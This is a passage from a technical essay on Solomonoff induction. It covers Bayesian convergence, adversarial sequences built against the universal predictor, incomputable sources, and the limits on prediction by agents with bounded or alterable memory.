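No program can calculate, for every error bound, a step after which the error stays below that bound, even for the world that prints only ones. As the previous section showed, the error after n ones is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Suppose a program could produce, for every k, a step g(k) after which the error stays below 2^(−k). That program and the number k would together describe g(k) + 1. Describing k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits, so the error after g(k) + 1 ones would be at least some constant divided by k². For large k this is more than 2^(−k),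 which contradicts the supposition.

Egorov's theorem, a standard result about ordinary probabilities, shows that convergence with probability one implies almost-uniform convergence. For any given μ, we can exclude a set of sequences with a total probability of, say, 1%, so that for each level of accuracy there is a single step after which the predictions stay that accurate on all the remaining sequences. An agent can therefore know that there is a step after which, with 99% probability, its errors stay below 0.01, but it has no general method for working out whether it has reached that step.

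### Certainty of one's own success

Egorov's theorem depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. This rule is also central to an objection to Bayesian convergence theorems that Gordon Belot raised in the 2013 paper *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). For any event that concerns the whole sequence, a Bayesian with a countably additive prior is certain from the start that her probability for it will tend to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Belot argues that this certainty is immodest, because her probabilities will fail to converge to the truth on a great many sequences.

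Suppose an agent wonders whether the ones in a binary sequence will eventually stop. She gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin, under which they almost certainly never stop, and spreads the other 1/2 over all the sequences in which they do. An adversary can feed her zeros until she is 90% sure that the ones have stopped, then a run that looks like fair coin flips until she is 90% sure that they will continue, and so on forever. The ones never stop, but she keeps returning to 90% confidence that they have. The adversary can start this after any finite history, so sequences on which her opinion never settles are typical in the topological sense, even though she gives them a total probability of zero.

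Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the objection has no force against Bayesians who don't treat countable additivity as a requirement of rationality. If probabilities need only add up over finitely many events, a Bayesian can give her own failure a positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart developed this reply in 2019. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues criticized the topological standard in 2018. By that standard, it is also typical for the proportion of ones to swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, so an agent who conformed to it would need extreme opinions about frequencies. This seems a strong reply to the claim that the failures are numerous in any sense that should worry a Bayesian, but it doesn't remove her certainty that she will succeed.

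An agent who gives up countable additivity can lose almost-uniform convergence, as Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) show in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*. They take no side on Belot's objection. Nielsen claimed in 2021 that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for almost-uniform convergence when probabilities are only finitely additive. The first is that events decided after finitely many observations can approximate any event as closely as desired. The second is that countable additivity still holds for the time at which the agent's probability for an event first passes a given threshold. Khan and colleagues prove that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In their counterexample, the agent's opinions converge to the truth with probability one. For any single level of accuracy, one can exclude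 an improbable set of sequences and find a date by which the agent's opinions reach that accuracy on all the others, but no single improbable set works for every level. They also construct finitely additive probabilities that keep almost-uniform convergence, so a humble Bayesian may still have the stronger guarantee, but she has to prove it for her own prior.

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees success if the generating measure is computable, and a person can accept the theorem while doubting that the measure is computable. The agent in Belot's argument is less modest because it takes all its probabilities from P. Since P is countably additive, the agent assigns probability 1 to its opinion about any such event converging to the truth.

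## Worlds and predictors outside the guarantee

Solomonoff's theorem requires that the bits come from a computable measure and that the agent predict with M itself, which no program can calculate. M still predicts many incomputable sources well, but on some it can be wrong at every step. Any computable substitute for M fails on some computable sequence.

### A sequence built against M

An adversary with access to M's predictions can defeat them by always appending the bit that has the lower probability under M, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this construction for an arbitrary predictor and credits it to Shane Legg.

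Each bit of the sequence is the one to which M assigns the lower probability, and that probability is below 1/2 because M(0|x) and M(1|x) sum to less than one. The sequence is deterministic, so the correct probability of each bit is 1, and M's error is more than 1/2 at every step. After n steps the squared errors add up to more than n/4, whereas Solomonoff's theorem, if it applied, would keep their sum below a fixed limit. An agent that predicts the more probable bit is wrong every time, except perhaps at ties. Rescaling doesn't change which bit is more probable, so the normalised prior P also fails on this sequence.

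The sequence can't be computable, because M's predictions converge on every computable sequence. But a program can approximate it by raising its lower bounds on M(x0) and M(x1), guessing the next bit from the current bounds, and revising the guess as the bounds improve. Unless the two weights are exactly equal, the guesses eventually settle on the right bit, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Sequences that a program can approximate in this way are *limit-computable*, and a machine that could look up solutions to the halting problem could compute them outright. If the weights are equal, the guesses might keep changing forever. The adversary can avoid this by accepting any bit to which M gives a probability below 1/2. At least one such bit always exists, and the resulting sequence is also limit-computable.

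M gives the first n bits of the anti-M sequence a weight of at most 2^(−n), so the sequence is random for a fair coin, like Hutter and Muchnik's α. Computable predictors can't do much better on it than M. Let a predictor's score be the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred, so that lower scores are better and a predictor that always assigns 1/2 scores n. By dominance, M's score is never more than k bits above that of a predictor with a k-bit program, whatever the source of the data. M scores at least n on this sequence, so a predictor with a 100-bit program scores at least n − 100, which is at most 100 bits better than coin-flipping, however large n is.

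### Coins with an incomputable bias

A source can be much harder to compute than the anti-M sequence and still be easy to predict. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability r, where r is an incomputable number. Leike shows that M does not merge strongly with the coin's measure, so M's forecasts of the whole future need not become accurate. But M merges with it "almost weakly", which means that for any fixed horizon, such as the next ten bits, the total variation distance between M's forecast and the true distribution, averaged over all steps so far, tends to zero with probability one. Large errors may recur forever, but the fraction of steps on which they occur tends to zero.

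Leike states that strong merging fails for every incomputable r. A short argument proves this for all but countably many of them. The events "the long-run frequency of ones is r" are mutually exclusive for different values of r, so their probabilities under P total at most 1, and only countably many can be positive. For any other r, P gives probability zero to an event that is certain under the coin's measure, and no finite amount of data can raise that probability. The argument applies to any prior, so no prior merges strongly with every coin. Leike, who credits this result to Daniil Ryabko, concludes that the failure is not a defect of Solomonoff's prior.

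The weaker convergence holds because M dominates every coin with a rational bias, and some of these biases are as close to r as desired. We can also derive it from Laplace's rule, which is computable and therefore has a place in M's average. For any r, the coin gives a string of length n at most n + 1 times the probability that Laplace's rule gives it. If the shortest program for the rule has 50 bits (an invented figure), the total divergence between the coin's predictions and M's over n steps is at most

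50 · ln 2 + ln(n + 1).

For a million tosses this is about 48.5, so the expected total of the squared errors is at most 24.2. M is therefore off by more than 0.1 on at most about 2,420 tosses on average. For a billion tosses, that maximum rises only to about 2,770. Unlike in Solomonoff's theorem, the total keeps growing, but so slowly that the average error per toss goes to zero.

Most real numbers are not even limit-computable, so a coin with a typical real number as its bias is further from computable than the anti-M sequence. Yet computable measures can approximate any coin almost perfectly, while none of them predicts the anti-M sequence much better than a fair coin does. How closely computable measures can approximate a source therefore matters more than how incomputable it is.

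### Regular bits among arbitrary ones

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied sequences that are only partly regular. In 0011110011, for example, every second bit copies the one before it, and the other bits are arbitrary. If the arbitrary bits came from a fair coin, the whole sequence would have a computable measure and Solomonoff's theorem would apply. But they could instead follow the anti-M sequence. The same problem arises in practice in classification, where an agent sees an image of a character, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. A simple rule may map images to labels even if the images follow no computable distribution.

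Lattimore and colleagues proved that P learns such patterns. Suppose a program either predicts the next bit or abstains for every possible history. If it makes infinitely many predictions along some sequence and all are correct, the probability that P gives to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1, however irregular the rest of the sequence is. M's predictions, however, can fail to converge even for simple copying.

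The proof compares the weights of the right and wrong continuations at a position where the pattern fixes the next bit. A program that breaks the pattern has a first violation, so a second program can run it, detect that violation and halt there. The weight of the wrong continuation is therefore at most a constant times the weight of programs that print the sequence so far with the wrong bit added and then halt. Changing that last bit to the right one adds only a constant to the length of such a program, so the wrong continuation's weight is also at most a constant times the weight of programs that print the right continuation and halt. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that, for every infinite sequence, programs that print exactly a given beginning and then halt account for a vanishing share of M's weight on that beginning as it gets longer. The weight of the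 wrong continuation therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the right one.

This ratio determines P's prediction but not M's, because some of M's weight may belong to programs that print nothing after x. Suppose programs that print the right bit next account for 30% of M(x), programs that print the wrong bit account for 0.3%, and programs that print nothing more account for the other 69.7%. M then gives the right bit a probability of 0.3, whereas P gives it 0.3/0.303, or about 0.99.

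To show that the missing share can stay large, Lattimore and colleagues construct a string z on which almost all programs stall. For a chosen number n, a program keeps raising its lower bounds on M. Whenever it finds that one continuation of z weighs more than 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each appended bit excludes more than 2^(−n) of weight, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. At the end, both continuations of z weigh at most 2^(−n). But the program needs only n to produce z, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which is far larger than 2^(−n) when n is large. Nearly all of M(z) therefore belongs to programs that print z and nothing more, such as the search program itself, which runs forever without printing another bit.

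The construction then joins strings of this kind into an infinite sequence and writes every bit twice. A program that stalls on the original sequence corresponds to one that stalls on the doubled sequence just before a copied bit. M's probability for the copied bit is therefore below 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

This failure is much milder than the one on the anti-M sequence. M's probability for the correct copy stays above a positive constant while its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero, so an agent that predicts the more probable bit eventually gets every copy right. Whether the probability of the correct copy converges to one depends on Solomonoff's normalisation, which makes no difference to most convergence results. The theorem does not limit the number of errors, and in 2011 Lattimore and colleagues left open whether it extends to noisy patterns, such as copying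 that is right nine times out of ten.

### Why no program can replace M

The adversary's method works against any predictor, and if the predictor is computable, so is the sequence that defeats it. The same method, with a threshold of 2/3 instead of 1/2, showed that no program can list the computable measures. Against Laplace's rule, with ties again going to 0, the adversary produces the sequence 010101…. The rule starts with equal probabilities, so the adversary picks 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the adversary picks 1. This restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. On this sequence, Laplace's rule never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2.

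Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) examines the argument in detail. Putnam showed that no such formula can satisfy two conditions together. The first is that if a computable hypothesis is true, the probability of its next instance must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. The second is that it must be possible to compute, at any stage, a number of further confirming instances that would bring the probability above 1/2.

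Carnap replied that some of these patterns were not worth detecting. One of Putnam's examples was a hypothesis about the objects at prime-numbered positions, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. He also thought scientists could avoid this problem by proposing hypotheses over time and using the first one on the list that fits the data. This method finds any true hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg answers that the comparison is unfair because it sets a general scheme against a specific formula. Once we fix how the hypotheses are proposed, the method faces the same dilemma as a Bayesian prior.

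M satisfies Putnam's first condition, so it can't be computable. Its predictions are even harder to compute than its weights. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but M(1|x) is the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), and as the lower bounds on both rise, their ratio can move in either direction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, and *Solomonoff induction* gives a short proof. If a program could do this, it could print ones until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, print a single 0, and repeat. Each run of ones would end, because M's probability for another 1 would converge to 1 if the ones continued forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give a 1 more than half the probability just before each of infinitely many zeros, which contradicts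 M's convergence on computable sequences.

M's and P's predictions are both still limit-computable, so normalisation makes prediction no harder in this respect. Another repair is to remove the contribution of every program that eventually stops printing, instead of rescaling M. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the result is not even limit-computable for some universal machines.

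A more powerful predictor would face the same problem. A machine with solutions to the halting problem could calculate M's predictions, but the adversary could use the same solutions to calculate the anti-M sequence. Hutter proved that, correspondingly, no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. If the class of sources includes everything as complex as the predictor, it therefore always includes one on which the predictor fails.

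The argument also applies to every usable approximation to M. For example, an agent might run all programs of up to 30 bits for a million steps each and average the predictions of those that reproduce the history. If it also has a rule for when no program reproduces the history, it is a computable predictor, so some computable sequence defeats it. A larger budget adds more hypotheses but never includes all the computable ones.

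*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* further concludes that approximations to M need not merge with each other, since one may give probability zero to a computable sequence to which another gives a positive probability. This creates a conflict between two replies that defenders of the theory often give. They answer the charge that M is incomputable by pointing to approximations, and the charge that M depends on an arbitrary choice of machine by pointing out that priors based on different machines merge in the long run.

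Suppose one agent uses Laplace's rule alone, while another gives half its initial weight to the rule and half to the hypothesis that 0 and 1 alternate forever. If the bits do alternate, the second agent becomes nearly certain that they always will, while the first continues to give this probability zero. As they see more data, the total variation distance between their predictions for the entire future tends to 1, its largest possible value, even though both agents are computable. Requiring all approximations to agree on which sequences are possible would prevent this, but only by ruling out some computable sequences from the start.

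### M as an ideal standard

Solomonoff accepted that M is incomputable and proposed in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, M is like perfect rationality in some theories of knowledge, an ideal that people can try to approach but cannot attain. Raising the limits on program length and running time brings an approximation closer to M, and removing them recovers M exactly.

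The scoring argument used on the anti-M sequence partly supports this view. On every sequence, M's score is within a constant of the score of any given computable predictor. This holds whatever the source of the data. If all the methods people can build are computable, then wherever one of them succeeds, M does about as well. *Solomonoff induction* compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that induction might fail but argued that it would succeed if any method could.

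M is compared with computable predictors but is not computable itself, so if only computable predictors count as possible methods, M is not a possible method. Counting limit-computable predictors as well would include M, but some of those predictors succeed where M fails, such as one built to print the anti-M sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right and that no universal learning method exists.

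*Solomonoff induction* also argues that the ideal may give little practical guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and limits. Every approximation loses the universal convergence that made M attractive, and the theory does not determine which approximations will do better in the short term. The remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible. If computability is not required, it is unclear why one should prefer M to a plain average over the computable measures, which has no missing weight and converges on the same sources.

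An approximation still has a guarantee relative to the hypotheses it includes. An agent that averages a million computable predictors with equal initial weights never scores more than 20 bits worse than the best of them, on any sequence. This is a good reason to include many predictors, but it follows from the averaging alone and does not depend on M. The objection to M as a practical guide therefore seems largely right, though it does not affect the theorem about M.

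### Whether nature is computable

People usually defend the premise that the generating measure is computable by appealing to the physical Church–Turing thesis. In the version needed here, the thesis is that a program can calculate the probabilities of any physical process to any desired precision. The original Church–Turing thesis concerns what people can calculate by following rules, so evidence for it does not settle what nature can do. *Solomonoff induction* cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that he knew of no reason why nature should share the computational limits of statisticians.

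One reason to believe the physical thesis is that scientists test theories by calculating their predictions, and the theories that have passed these tests give probabilities that programs can calculate, at least in the cases tested. The premise also requires less than the thesis, because it concerns only one agent's observations. Suppose the device that Ana watches printed the digits of the incomputable number θ in the even places instead of those of π. The device would be incomputable, but Ana sees only the coin flips in the odd places, so her observations would still follow the measure of a fair coin.

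However, the success of computable theories is weaker evidence that the world is computable than it seems. Scientists can test only theories that let them calculate predictions, so even in an incomputable world they would find computable theories wherever such theories were good approximations. Measurements also have limited precision, so they can't show that a physical constant is a computable number.

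Incomputable constants would do little harm to prediction, as the coin example shows. Whether they violate the premise depends on how we describe the source. Suppose nature draws a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability one, the bias is incomputable, and so is the measure of the coin with that bias. But if we include the draw in the process, the measure is that of Laplace's rule, which is computable. P merges strongly with Laplace's rule, though not with the measure of the particular coin.

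A process that behaved like the anti-M sequence would be far more damaging, and no agent could be sure of recognising it. Any finite record fits some computable measure, such as one that prints the record and then zeros forever, and the anti-M sequence passes every computable test for being coin flips. *Solomonoff induction* therefore treats the claim that we will only ever meet computable sources as an inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate.

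The physical thesis also conflicts with the premise that the agent predicts with M, because a physical agent that did so would be carrying out an incomputable physical process. Anyone who uses the thesis to defend the theorem's assumption about the world must therefore treat M as an ideal that nothing in that world can implement. If some physical agent did predict with M, the thesis would be false, and a world that could respond to the agent's predictions could produce the anti-M sequence.

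## What the agent's state must retain

Solomonoff's theorem also assumes that every prediction uses the whole history. Few agents keep such a record, and for many sources they don't need one. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the order of the tosses makes no difference to any forecast about that coin.

Suppose an agent's state is a function s(x) of the history x. If s(x) = x, the state is a complete record. A lossy state has the same value for two or more histories, so the agent can't tell which of them it has seen.

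### Sufficient states

A state s(x) is *predictively sufficient* for a class of measures if the agent can calculate the same probabilities for the future from s(x) as from the history x, whatever initial weights it gives the measures. Two histories x and y can safely share a state if every measure μ in the class gives each continuation the same probability after x as after y, and if the ratio of μ(x) to μ(y) is the same for every μ. The second condition ensures that x and y are equally good evidence for and against each measure.

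A coin that lands heads with probability θ gives every string of h heads and t tails the probability θ^h · (1 − θ)^t, regardless of order. The two counts are therefore sufficient for the class of all coins. A thousand tosses have 2^1000 possible histories but only 1,001 possible pairs of counts.

The agent must also be able to compute its new state from the old state and the new bit, since it keeps nothing else. The counts can be updated this way, but some short summaries can't. Feng and Meng (2026) point out in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* that it takes only about log₂ n bits to write down how many of the last n bits were ones. But to update this number, the agent must subtract the bit that is leaving the window, and the number doesn't show whether that bit was a 0 or a 1. For one source, they prove that keeping such a count to a fixed accuracy takes memory proportional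 to n. They also note that if two histories of the same length share a state, they still share one after any common continuation, so the agent can't tell them apart later, when the difference begins to matter.

### Causal states

An agent that already knows the process can often forget far more. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) groups the process's possible pasts into *causal states*, with two pasts in the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for the entire future. The theory covers stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time.

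Suppose a process always prints a 1 after a 0, and tosses a fair coin to choose the next bit after a 1. All pasts that end in 0 form one causal state and all pasts that end in 1 form the other, so the agent needs to remember only the last bit. A coin known to be fair has a single causal state, so predicting it takes no memory.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the whole past and that no equally good set of states is simpler. If a state contained pasts from two causal states, the agent's forecast would be a weighted average of two different forecasts, which is more uncertain than those forecasts are on average. An equally good set of states can therefore subdivide the causal states but can't mix them, except for pasts with total probability zero. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, states that predict this well also support the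 best possible decisions under any reasonable measure of loss.

An agent that has just started watching a process may not know which causal state the process is in. For example, if 0 and 1 alternate, an agent that doesn't know which comes next has to see one bit to find out. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) uses "transient" for the states in this initial stage and "recurrent" for the states the process keeps returning to.

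Some processes have infinitely many causal states, but an agent may need only an approximation of the current one. Feng and Meng describe an alarm that depends on a hidden regime, either quiet or busy. The regime persists from one step to the next with probability 4/5, and the alarm sounds with probability 1/10 in the quiet regime and 9/10 in the busy one. To predict the alarm, the agent needs the probability that the regime will be busy at the next step. This starts at 0.5, rises to 0.74 after one alarm and to about 0.777 after two, and longer histories keep producing new values. The agent can round these values because each observation reduces the effect of earlier rounding errors. For sources like this one, Feng and Meng prove that an agent with a memory of order log(1/ε) bits can answer every question about the future to accuracy ε, however far ahead the question looks.

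In all these examples, the agent must know the process to sort histories into causal states, but an agent that relies on universal induction does not know it.

### Why no summary works for every computable measure

Suppose an agent is in the same state after two different histories, x and y, neither of which is the beginning of the other. Consider a source that tosses a fair coin once and then prints either x followed by zeros forever or y followed by ones forever. The next bit is certain to be 0 after x and 1 after y. The agent has to make the same forecast in both cases, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them.

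If x is the beginning of y, a deterministic source is enough to make the agent fail. It prints y and then the opposite of the bit that followed x. The agent is in the same state after x and after y, but the correct forecasts are opposite. Both of these sources are computable, and the agent fails on them even if it knows which source it faces. A state is therefore sufficient at every moment for all computable measures only if it determines the entire history.

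A single failure of this kind does not prevent convergence. For example, the counts of 0s and 1s are the same after 01 and 10, so they fail on a source that prints 01000… or 10111… with equal probability. After two bits, an agent that knows the source but keeps only the counts gives each continuation probability 1/2. The third bit shows which sequence is being printed, and the agent makes no further errors.

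### A bit that keeps coming back

For some other sources, the failure is permanent. Suppose the first bit is random, the bits at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on repeat it, and all the others are fair coin flips. This source has a short program. Given the full history, each repeated bit is certain, and M's errors on these bits tend to zero with probability one.

Suppose that an agent keeps only the last 1,000 bits. When it predicts the bit at position 1,024, its window still contains the copy at position 512. At position 2,048 and every later repeat, the previous copy is too far back, and the window contains only coin flips unrelated to the first bit. The agent's best forecast is then 1/2, which gives an error of 1/2 each time, so the sum of its squared errors is infinite. A window of a million bits only postpones the first of these failures to position 2,097,152.

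Storing the first bit as well solves the problem for an agent that knows the source and the current position. The agent has to keep this bit even when it doesn't affect the next forecast. After position 2, for instance, the next bit is a coin flip whatever the first bit was, but an agent that discarded the first bit then would have no basis for a forecast at position 4. This is why Shalizi and Crutchfield define causal states by the whole future and not by the next observation.

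An agent that doesn't know the source also needs the evidence for the rule. If it starts with equal weights on the repeating source and a fair coin, it must keep the first bit, the position, and whether every repeat so far has matched. After ten matches, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the repeating source. Each added hypothesis may depend on a different part of the record, and for the class of all computable measures the agent needs the whole record.

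The 1,000-bit window never stops failing, but it fails rarely, only nine times in the first million bits. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove a general bound on the average error of such windows. If the past and the future share at most I bits of information, the best forecast from the last L observations has an average error of at most I/L bits per step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecast based on the whole past. In the example, the past and the future share only the first bit, so I is 1 and the window's average error is at most 0.001. The error is limited because, when missing history makes a forecast poor, the next observation reveals some of that history, and there are only I bits to reveal. Sharan and colleagues take this partly as a warning, since a predictor can have a low average error and still fail completely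 to use distant events.

The failure can also occur at every step. In a source that Feng and Meng study, each bit is a noisy copy of the bit n positions earlier. Suppose each copy is correct with probability 3/4. Any n consecutive bits are independent fair coin flips, so an agent that keeps only the last n − 1 bits can only forecast 1/2. The correct probability is always 3/4 or 1/4, so the forecast is off by 1/4 every time. This is consistent with the bound of Sharan and colleagues, because the source's past and future share about 0.19n bits of information.

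### Machines with a fixed number of states

A window is only one way to use limited memory. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the exact limit for every machine with m states on a very simple task. A coin has one of two known biases, with prior probabilities π₀ and π₁. After each toss, the machine changes its state by a fixed rule, which may involve chance, and guesses which coin it is watching. Let γ be the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two coins give to an outcome, divided by the smallest. The lowest possible long-run error rate is

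P* = (2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1) / (γ^(m−1) − 1),

unless one coin is so probable in advance that the machine does best to ignore the tosses. If the two coins are equally probable, the numerator becomes γ^((m−1)/2) − 1. This is a factor of the denominator, so the formula reduces to

P* = 1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

If two coins land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so γ is 2.25. With five states, P* is 1/(1 + 2.25²), or about 0.165, so the machine is wrong at least that often, however many tosses it sees. An agent that keeps both counts and goes with the majority has a lower error rate after only 23 tosses, and its error rate tends to zero as the tosses continue.

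The obvious five-state machine moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, and stays put if there is no further state in that direction. With the 0.6 coin, it spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below. If it guesses at random in the middle state, it is wrong about 27.5% of the time. Hellman and Cover improved on this by having the machine leave an end state only with some small probability when a toss points away from it. The machine then spends almost all its time in the two end states, with 1.5⁴ (about 5.06) times as long in the top one as in the bottom one, which brings the error rate close to 16.5%.

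*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) explains why no machine can do better. Each state is evidence about the coin, because the machine spends more time in it with one coin than with the other. If we rank the states by this evidence, the odds change by at most a factor of γ from one state to the next, so the odds in the first and last of m states differ by at most a factor of γ^(m−1). Adding states reduces the error quickly, and 13 are enough to bring it below 1% in this example, but no finite number brings it to zero.

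The same limit can hold for a hostile source. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary choose the bias of each toss after seeing the machine's past states. If the bias must be at least 0.6 under one hypothesis and at most 0.4 under the other, the limit for five states is still 16.5%. If the bias could be any number, a machine with a fixed number of states can't learn it exactly. In *Estimating a Probability Using Finite Memory*, Leighton and Rivest (1986) proved that the mean squared error of an n-state machine's estimate is at best of order 1/n.

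These limits apply to machines whose rule doesn't change over time. Berg and colleagues recount that Thomas Cover found a four-state machine whose error tends to zero if an external clock can change its rule, and that Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three. Cover's method divides the tosses into blocks and looks for unbroken runs, of heads in one block and tails in the next. For the coins above, the runs in the i-th pair of blocks could have length log₂ i, rounded to a whole number. The machine changes its guess only when a run succeeds. With the 0.6 coin, a run of heads succeeds with probability about i^(−0.74). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so runs of heads keep succeeding. A run of tails succeeds with probability about i^(−1.32). These have a finite sum, so only finitely many runs of tails succeed, and the machine's guess eventually stays right. The machine needs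 one bit for the guess and another for whether the current run is unbroken, but the clock has to supply i.

*A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) shows that a machine with eight states and a clock can determine whether a coin's bias is rational, with only finitely many mistakes, unless the bias belongs to a certain negligible set of irrational numbers. The clock isn't counted among the eight states, but it is extra memory, since an agent without one needs about log₂ n bits to count n steps.

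But even with a clock, no fixed number of states is enough for all computable measures. Suppose a machine has eight states and its input is one of the 16 sequences that repeat a four-bit block forever. At any moment, at least two of these sequences must put the machine in the same state. They differ somewhere in the next four bits, and until then the machine receives the same input from both. It therefore makes the same forecast for both at the first difference, so its error on one of them is at least 1/2. This means that in every stretch of four steps, the machine makes an error of at least 1/2 on some sequence. Since there are only 16 sequences, it must make infinitely many such errors on at least one of them. A machine with more states fails in the same way on sequences that repeat longer blocks.

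### Memory that the world can alter

The agents discussed so far forget according to a fixed rule. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider agents whose memory is part of the world, so the world can rewrite it. These agents act as well as observe, and their memory is a list of actions and observations.

An agent that chooses its actions by a deterministic rule can sometimes prove that its record is false by checking whether it would have taken each recorded action after the preceding observations. An agent that only makes predictions has no actions to check, and even for an agent that acts, the test is weak. For example, the world could repeatedly let the record grow by ten entries, delete the last five and change the last remaining observation. The recorded actions would always fit the agent's rule, but after 1,000 steps the record would contain only about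 500 entries, and the world would have altered it about 100 times.

With a reliable clock, the agent could detect the missing entries, but not every forgery. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that a world could alternate forever between a record of all-0 observations and one of all-1 observations. An agent that only wants to predict well eventually responds to either record in a computable way, so the world can compute which actions to write down. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge is much harder to deceive because no program can consistently predict its actions, so the world could make only finitely many changes that the agent would not detect.

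Memory loss can also make predictable behavior a disadvantage. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, and the world resets the agent's memory after every step. From the third step on, the agent receives a reward only if its action differs from its second action. After each reset, a deterministic agent is in the same state and takes the same action, so it never receives the reward, while an agent that chooses at random receives it about half the time.

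A genuine record can become less useful because it might have been altered. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains, so she arrives in the same state whichever route she took. A rule that uses only her present state must therefore assign each route a probability of 50%. *What if I went by the Sea?* argues that a traveller who came by the mountains should remain confident of her route. That confidence would have to depend on something other than her present state, but the predictors considered here can use nothing else. If the guardians replaced memories of the sea only 1% of the time, her present state alone would justify 99% confidence that she came by the mountains.

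An agent that can't trust its record and doesn't know how much time has passed could treat its current memory m as its only data. Orseau and Ring propose a universal prior over memories for such an agent. They give each time step a weight, with a finite sum that we can take to be 1. The probability of m under a program is the total weight of the steps at which that program produces m. The prior averages these probabilities over all programs, favouring simpler ones. A program that always produces m gives it probability 1. One that lists every possible memory once and reaches m at step 20 gives it only the weight of that step, which is 2^(−20) if the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Infinitely many steps can't all have the same positive weight, so early steps have to count for more. Orseau and Ring concede that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities, and they prove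 no convergence theorem for this prior.

### A checklist for the state

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) describes a model in which each new state of an observer is the old state with one bit added, so it contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls this unrealistic for human observers. Solomonoff's theorem can also apply to a state that isn't a literal transcript if the state meets five conditions, leaving aside whether the agent can read all of it.

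- It preserves order. Suppose that an agent keeps only the counts of zeros and ones, and gives equal initial weights to 010101… and 00110011…. After 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on bits, both sequences have produced one more 0 than 1, but the next bit is 1 in the first sequence and 0 in the second. The agent will forecast 1/2 at each of these steps forever.

- Nothing that later forecasts need goes missing again and again. A single loss does limited harm. If an agent loses its first j bits but keeps everything after them, the remaining sequence still follows a computable measure, namely μ conditional on the lost bits. The shortest program for this measure is at most a little more than j bits longer than the one for μ, so the limit on the total squared error rises by only about 0.35 per lost bit. Repeated losses can add up without limit.

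- It can grow without bound, though growth alone is not enough, and how many bits suffice at a given time is a separate question. Suppose that, before each position n, an agent keeps only the last n/2 − 1 bits. Its memory grows forever, but at each repeat in the repeated-bit example it has just lost the previous copy.

- A program can encode and decode it. An agent may compress its history, for example, if a program can restore it. Incomputable encodings can ruin prediction even if they lose nothing. Suppose that an agent flips each bit of its history wherever the anti-M sequence has a 1, and then applies M to the result. In a world that prints only zeros, the encoded history is the anti-M sequence itself, so M's error is more than 1/2 at every step. Müller accordingly requires a computable rule for reading an observer's state out of a physical system. Under this condition, the choice of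 code should not matter. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which presents Müller's model, locates the meaning of a state in its computable relations to other states and not in the particular bits that describe it.

- Old entries stay as they were. Random errors at the moment of recording are less harmful. If each bit has a 10% chance of being stored wrongly but never changes afterwards, the record is still a growing sequence with a computable measure. M's predictions then converge to the correct probabilities for the next recorded bit, given the record, although these may differ from the probabilities given the true history. But if old entries change, successive predictions no longer depend on longer and longer beginnings of a single sequence, so the proof of convergence fails.

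## How much information is enough at a finite time

An agent with a complete and unaltered record still has only a finite history x when it makes a forecast. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that M's errors become small in the long run, but not that they are small after this particular x. Their size after x depends on how x has shifted M's weight among the hypotheses.

### Where the posterior weight lies

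After the history x, each hypothesis ν has a share of M's average, called its posterior weight:

w(ν|x) = 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)/M(x).

These shares add up to 1, and M's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts:

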